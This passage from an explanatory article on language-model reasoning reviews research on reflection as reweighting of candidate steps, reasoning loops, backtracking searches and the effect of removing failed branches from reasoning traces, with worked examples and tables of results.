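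The option Huginn abandoned was usually the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers replaced plausible wrong answers with unrelated ones, the period of uncertainty shortened by 54%. When they removed the right answer, the model never settled on an option. The set of options therefore affected how the provisional answers developed, as one would expect if the model compared them. A fuller test would change the internal support for one option and measure whether the others gain or lose support.

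More steps of this kind do not always help. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) tracked the candidate answers in another model over six continuous steps. It found that later steps could weaken the right answer after it had become the strongest candidate, sometimes enough for another answer to replace it.

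## A mathematical model of reflection as reweighting of paths

Experiments on hidden states have not settled whether language models weigh alternative paths. A mathematical model can still show how much reflection would help if it did shift probability between paths. Wolf and colleagues work this out for in-context search, in which a language model keeps its failed attempts in the text and tries again.

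Their model uses steps of reasoning instead of tokens, an approach they take from an earlier theory. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, illustrate it with a proof that a² + b² = 6c² has no solution in positive integers that share no common factors. Comparing the sizes of the two sides does not settle the question. Comparing remainders after division by 2 gives no contradiction, because a and b could both be odd. Division by 3 does, because the right side leaves a remainder of 0, while a² and b² each leave 0 or 1 and cannot both leave 0. After the failure with 2, the best move is to return to the choice of divisor rather than recheck the last line or restart the proof.

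### The update rule

The base model supplies the starting probability of each possible next step, known as the prior. After a failed attempt, the language model reflects and names one step as faulty. Each time it names a step, that step's score falls by a fixed amount, η (eta):

new score = original score − η × number of times the model has named the step

Lowering a step's score by η multiplies its weight by e^−η, as with the penalties on "wait" described earlier. The scores of all other steps stay the same.

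Suppose a solution reaches a fork where the wrong step has a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1. If reflection is right 75% of the time, η is ln 3, so each time reflection names a step, it divides that step's weight by 3.

| Times the model has named the wrong step | Weight of the wrong step | Weight of the right step | Probability of the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% |
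| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.1 | 75% |

Rejecting the wrong step can therefore make an unlikely step the favourite, whereas sampling from a sharpened distribution would make it even less likely.

The value of η comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose the model names a step with probability p if it is wrong and 1 − p if it is right. Each naming then multiplies the odds that the step is wrong by p / (1 − p), which gives:

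η = ln [p / (1 − p)]

At p = 50%, η is zero and reflection changes nothing. At p = 90%, naming the right step once would raise its probability from 10% to 50%.

Wolf and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, no other update gives the correct path a higher expected log probability. They suggest that RL may push language models towards a similar rule, because traces grow longer during RL, which can leave room for more attempts. They do not model RL training itself.

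The proof assumes that errors in reflection are independent. A language model that misreads a question may make the same mistaken criticism every time. If it makes that criticism three times, the rule counts all three, even though together they are no better evidence than one.

They also argue that a language model could learn the rule by imitating texts of efficient searches, but the condition in their proof is almost impossible to meet. For a search of 60 rounds with tolerances of 10%, it requires an average prediction loss below 0.00001. Even a perfect predictor has an average loss of 0.33 at a fork with probabilities of 90% and 10%. The proof would still work if the condition applied only to the loss above this minimum.

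### Why finding the earliest error saves so many attempts

The main theorem is that if reflection finds the earliest error often enough, the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with the length of the solution. The number can grow exponentially when the attempts are independent.

Suppose a solution has ten steps, each a fork like the one in the table. An independent attempt gets all ten right with probability 0.1^10, or once in ten billion attempts on average. The tree has 1,024 complete paths, so ruling out one failed path at a time would also be slow.

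However, only ten wrong steps branch directly off the correct path, and the first wrong step in every failed attempt is one of these ten. If the language model always names that step, each failure lowers the probability of that step and of every path beyond it. Naming each of the ten six times takes 60 failed attempts, after which the right step at each fork has a probability of 98.8% and the next attempt has an 88% chance of being right throughout.

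The number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps times the number of options per step. Reflection need not find the earliest error every time, as long as its other criticisms fall on later steps of the same wrong path. If it finds the earliest error half as often, the search takes roughly twice as many attempts.

The gain is large even at a single fork. If there are two possible steps and the right one has a probability of one in a million, independent sampling needs about a million attempts to find it. With η = ln 3, naming the wrong step 13 times makes the right one more likely than not.

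Wolf and colleagues confirmed the difference in growth by applying the rule to random trees with three options at each step. This test used no language model, so it checks only the mathematics.

### Late criticism and mistaken praise

The advantage disappears if reflection finds errors only late in a solution. Wolf and colleagues consider a language model that identifies errors only in the second half of a path until it has eliminated all the wrong steps there. Lowering the score of a late step does not affect the first step. If every wrong path keeps splitting in two, a solution of n steps has at least 2^(n/2) late steps to eliminate. For 40 steps, the model could fail about a million times and still be no more likely to choose the right first step.

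A short delay in criticism does less damage. If criticism comes up to two steps after the earliest error and each step has three options, the main term in the bound on the number of attempts grows by a factor of 1 + 3 + 9 = 13. This result also assumes that the language model eventually rejects a step once it has rejected every option that follows it.

The failure with late criticism depends on the rule's assumption that evidence about one step is irrelevant to earlier steps. A mathematician who reached ten dead ends after choosing a method would begin to doubt the method. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that a language model could also use a smarter update than theirs.

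The other failure result concerns praise, where reflection raises the score of a step that seems correct. If the step is wrong, the correct path becomes less likely, because the probabilities at each fork must add up to 1. In the example, praising the wrong step once would lower the probability of the right step from 10% to 3.6%.

This result alone does not establish Wolf and colleagues' conclusion that rejecting bad steps is much safer than reinforcing good ones. Mistakenly criticising the right step would also lower its probability from 10% to 3.6%. Their theory tolerates such mistakes because another theorem limits how often they happen. If the language model wrongly criticises each correct step at most five times, five more criticisms of each wrong step are enough to compensate. Wolf and colleagues do not test whether a similar limit would make praise safe. Their better argument is that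 a language model often cannot confirm that a step is right without solving the rest of the problem.

### Which assumptions are doubtful

The main theorem depends on several assumptions:

- At every point on a correct path, the base model gives the correct next steps at least some minimum probability.
- After failing in the same way a certain number of times, the language model finds the earliest error with at least some fixed probability.
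- Each criticism lowers the score of the named step by η and leaves all other scores unchanged.
- The language model does not resume from a step it has rejected, or from anything that follows that step.
- The search stops when it reaches a correct solution, and the model reflects only on failed attempts.

The minimum probability can be tiny, but reweighting cannot help if the base model would never propose the necessary idea. The stopping condition is harder to satisfy because a model solving an ordinary problem has to judge its own answer, whereas a program can check a finished proof in a formal language. Models that keep receiving "Wait" can move away from a right answer as well as towards one.

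The most doubtful assumption is that models do not return to rejected steps. Wolf and colleagues looked for such returns, which they call reasoning loops, in failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems. The table shows the share of failed attempts that contain a loop.

| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 model | Greedy decoding | Top-p sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 83% | 48% |
| 7 billion | 52% | 38% |
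| 14 billion | 44% | 28% |

The paper calls loops a major cause of failure. The table does not establish this, because it doesn't show how often successful traces loop, and a model may loop because it is already stuck. The table does show that real models often break the assumption, though the larger models did so less often.

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers independent evidence from another model, Qwen3-8B. A program compared each step of the model's reasoning with what the earlier steps had established. The tasks were logic puzzles, planning problems and the 24 Game, in which players combine numbers to make 24. The model sometimes returned to hypotheses it had already rejected and built on them. Compared with traces of the same length on the same task, traces with such returns had 1.42 times the odds of running out of tokens, but 0.66 times the odds of a wrong answer. These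 are only associations, but they suggest that returning to rejected ideas mainly wastes tokens.

Qwen3-8B also rejected hypotheses that could still have led to a solution. In the median case, the search that followed from such a rejection took up 37.5% of the trace. Words such as "alternatively" did not reliably indicate these mistakes. About half of the switches that a word-based detector flagged as premature left a branch that could no longer succeed. Expert annotators confirmed only 64% of the repetitions that the program flagged and 78% of the unsupported deductions, the category that includes false rejections.

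*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) compared a student model with the teacher model it had learned from, starting both just after the student had reached a contradiction. The teacher found the mistake immediately in every trace. In two traces, the student derived the same wrong condition and the same contradiction two or three more times before finding the mistake, so reaching a contradiction was not enough to make it avoid the step that caused it.

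### Tests on language models

To test whether a language model can find the earliest error, Wolf and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct chains of arithmetic and solutions to equations. Each contained one wrong calculation, and the later steps carried its result forward correctly. The model often identified the exact step, and most of its other answers were close to it.

This is an easy version of the task because the model was told that there was an error and could find it by repeating each calculation. Repeating the calculations would not reveal the error in the proof about a² + b² = 6c², where every statement about division by 2 is true but dividing by 2 does not lead to a proof. Finding an error is also harder without being told to look for one, as the confidence ratings in Theron's experiment showed.

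Another test measured how the pass rate changed along traces from the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter distilled models on AIME 2025. A program cut each trace about every 1,000 tokens and had the model answer 100 times from that point. In successful traces, the pass rate usually rose towards 100% in several stages, with some reversals, while in unsuccessful ones it stayed low and fluctuated.

Successful traces would show a rise under almost any theory, because their text ends with the right answer. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* found similarly uneven curves by letting models continue freely from each cut. The table describes the correct traces of six models on AIME 2024. Only the Qwen3 models are reasoning models.

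| Model | Sharp rise | Flat until a late rise | Sharp drop | No substantial reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% | 20% | 5% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 14% | 9.5% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 6% | 33% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 5% | 40% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55% | 10% | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 0% | 18% | 36% |

The pass rate rose for different reasons. In one trace, it rose when Qwen2.5-7B wrote that two unknowns had to be equal, and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. Very late rises were often lucky guesses that did not follow from the earlier working. In another experiment, a weaker model solved more problems after receiving the first 20% of a stronger model's trace. A pass rate can therefore rise because the text contains a useful new idea, even if the model does not reject any earlier step.

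Wolf and colleagues also measured how the pass rate changed between one "Wait" and the next in successful traces. Most changes were small, some were negative and a few were large gains. They added one percentage point to each pass rate and used a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 0% to 3% counts as much as one from 24% to 99%. Some of the apparent large gains may therefore be only a few more correct answers out of 100.

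The test closest to their theory used explicit rounds. The language model gave an answer, and a program then reopened its thinking with "Wait". After 100 or 1,000 more tokens, the program asked for a new answer, and the researchers estimated the pass rate from 20 samples. In some cases the pass rate rose from below 5% to nearly 100% within a few rounds, while in others it fell or did not change.

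A true pass rate as high as about 14% could produce no correct answers in 20 samples, so some starting pass rates may have been higher than measured. That would not explain a rise to nearly 100%, but extra reasoning could. Wolf and colleagues note that the added text may contain new work as well as reflection. They did not test a neutral filler in place of "Wait", so the gains may not be due to that word.

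The theory shows when reweighting would help, but it doesn't show that neural networks compute it. Pass rates can rise and fall in the same way whether a model lowers the score of a rejected step, finds a new idea or makes a lucky guess. A direct test would return a model to the same fork after it had criticised one option zero, one, two or three times. The rule predicts that the log odds of that option will fall by the same amount with each criticism, while the other options keep their probabilities relative to one another. None of these experiments measured this.

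### Removing failed attempts from the text

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a search that does not need reweighting. Their "diligent learner" writes one step at a time and can issue a command to return to an earlier step. A program then removes the failed branch, so the language model receives only the path from the question to the current step.

Suppose the model proposes a correct next step at least 10% of the time and no path is longer than 20 steps. With up to 60 tries at each step, the theorem then guarantees at least an 80% chance of success, with no more than 1,121 dead ends. In this example, the basic version of the theorem requires that the model backtrack to the wrong place no more than about once in 8,000 times. A relaxed version lets the model backtrack too short a distance more often, because it can backtrack again. Backtracking too far is still harmful, because it discards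 correct steps.

Removing failures also removes information. At the fork in the table, a language model with no record of its failures has a 10% chance of success on every try and needs ten tries on average. With reweighting, and reflection that always correctly identifies the mistaken step, it needs about three. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua still advise against keeping the whole search in the text, because a text full of failed branches would be unlike the model's training examples, which contain only the current path.

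Their approach requires training the model to backtrack, because textbooks mostly contain finished solutions. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) turns the theory into a training method, in which a checker labels successful and failed branches and the model learns to continue, finish or backtrack. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a related result for a simple path-finding problem. A model trained only on shortest paths can need exponentially many steps to recover from a wrong turn, whereas RL also trains the model on its own failures and can teach it to backtrack efficiently.

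*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* tested the effect of removing failed branches from existing reasoning traces. The researchers took 80 incorrect traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS 120B on mathematics problems. They cut each trace after its first or last failed branch and had the model continue with the branch in place, without it, or with a short summary instead. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer.

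| Model | Branch | Kept | Removed | Replaced by a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | First | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

The paper concludes that failed branches bias later reasoning. But part of the gain probably comes from selection, because all the traces had ended in wrong answers. The pass rate tends to fall along such traces, so returning to an earlier point would raise it even if the failed branch had done no harm.

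Comparing attempts with and without a summary is a fairer test of whether a record of failure helps, because the model continues from the same earlier point in both cases. Under the reweighting theory, knowing which branch failed should improve the next attempt. But accuracy was lower with a summary in all four comparisons, slightly in three and by 6.9 percentage points in the fourth.

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better on AIME 2025 with a majority vote among independent attempts than with successive attempts that built on earlier ones. A vote can correct occasional mistakes that a single final attempt cannot, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping failures in the text. But if these models had used their failures as efficiently as the theorem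 allows, the successive attempts should have had a large advantage on problems that a single attempt rarely solves.
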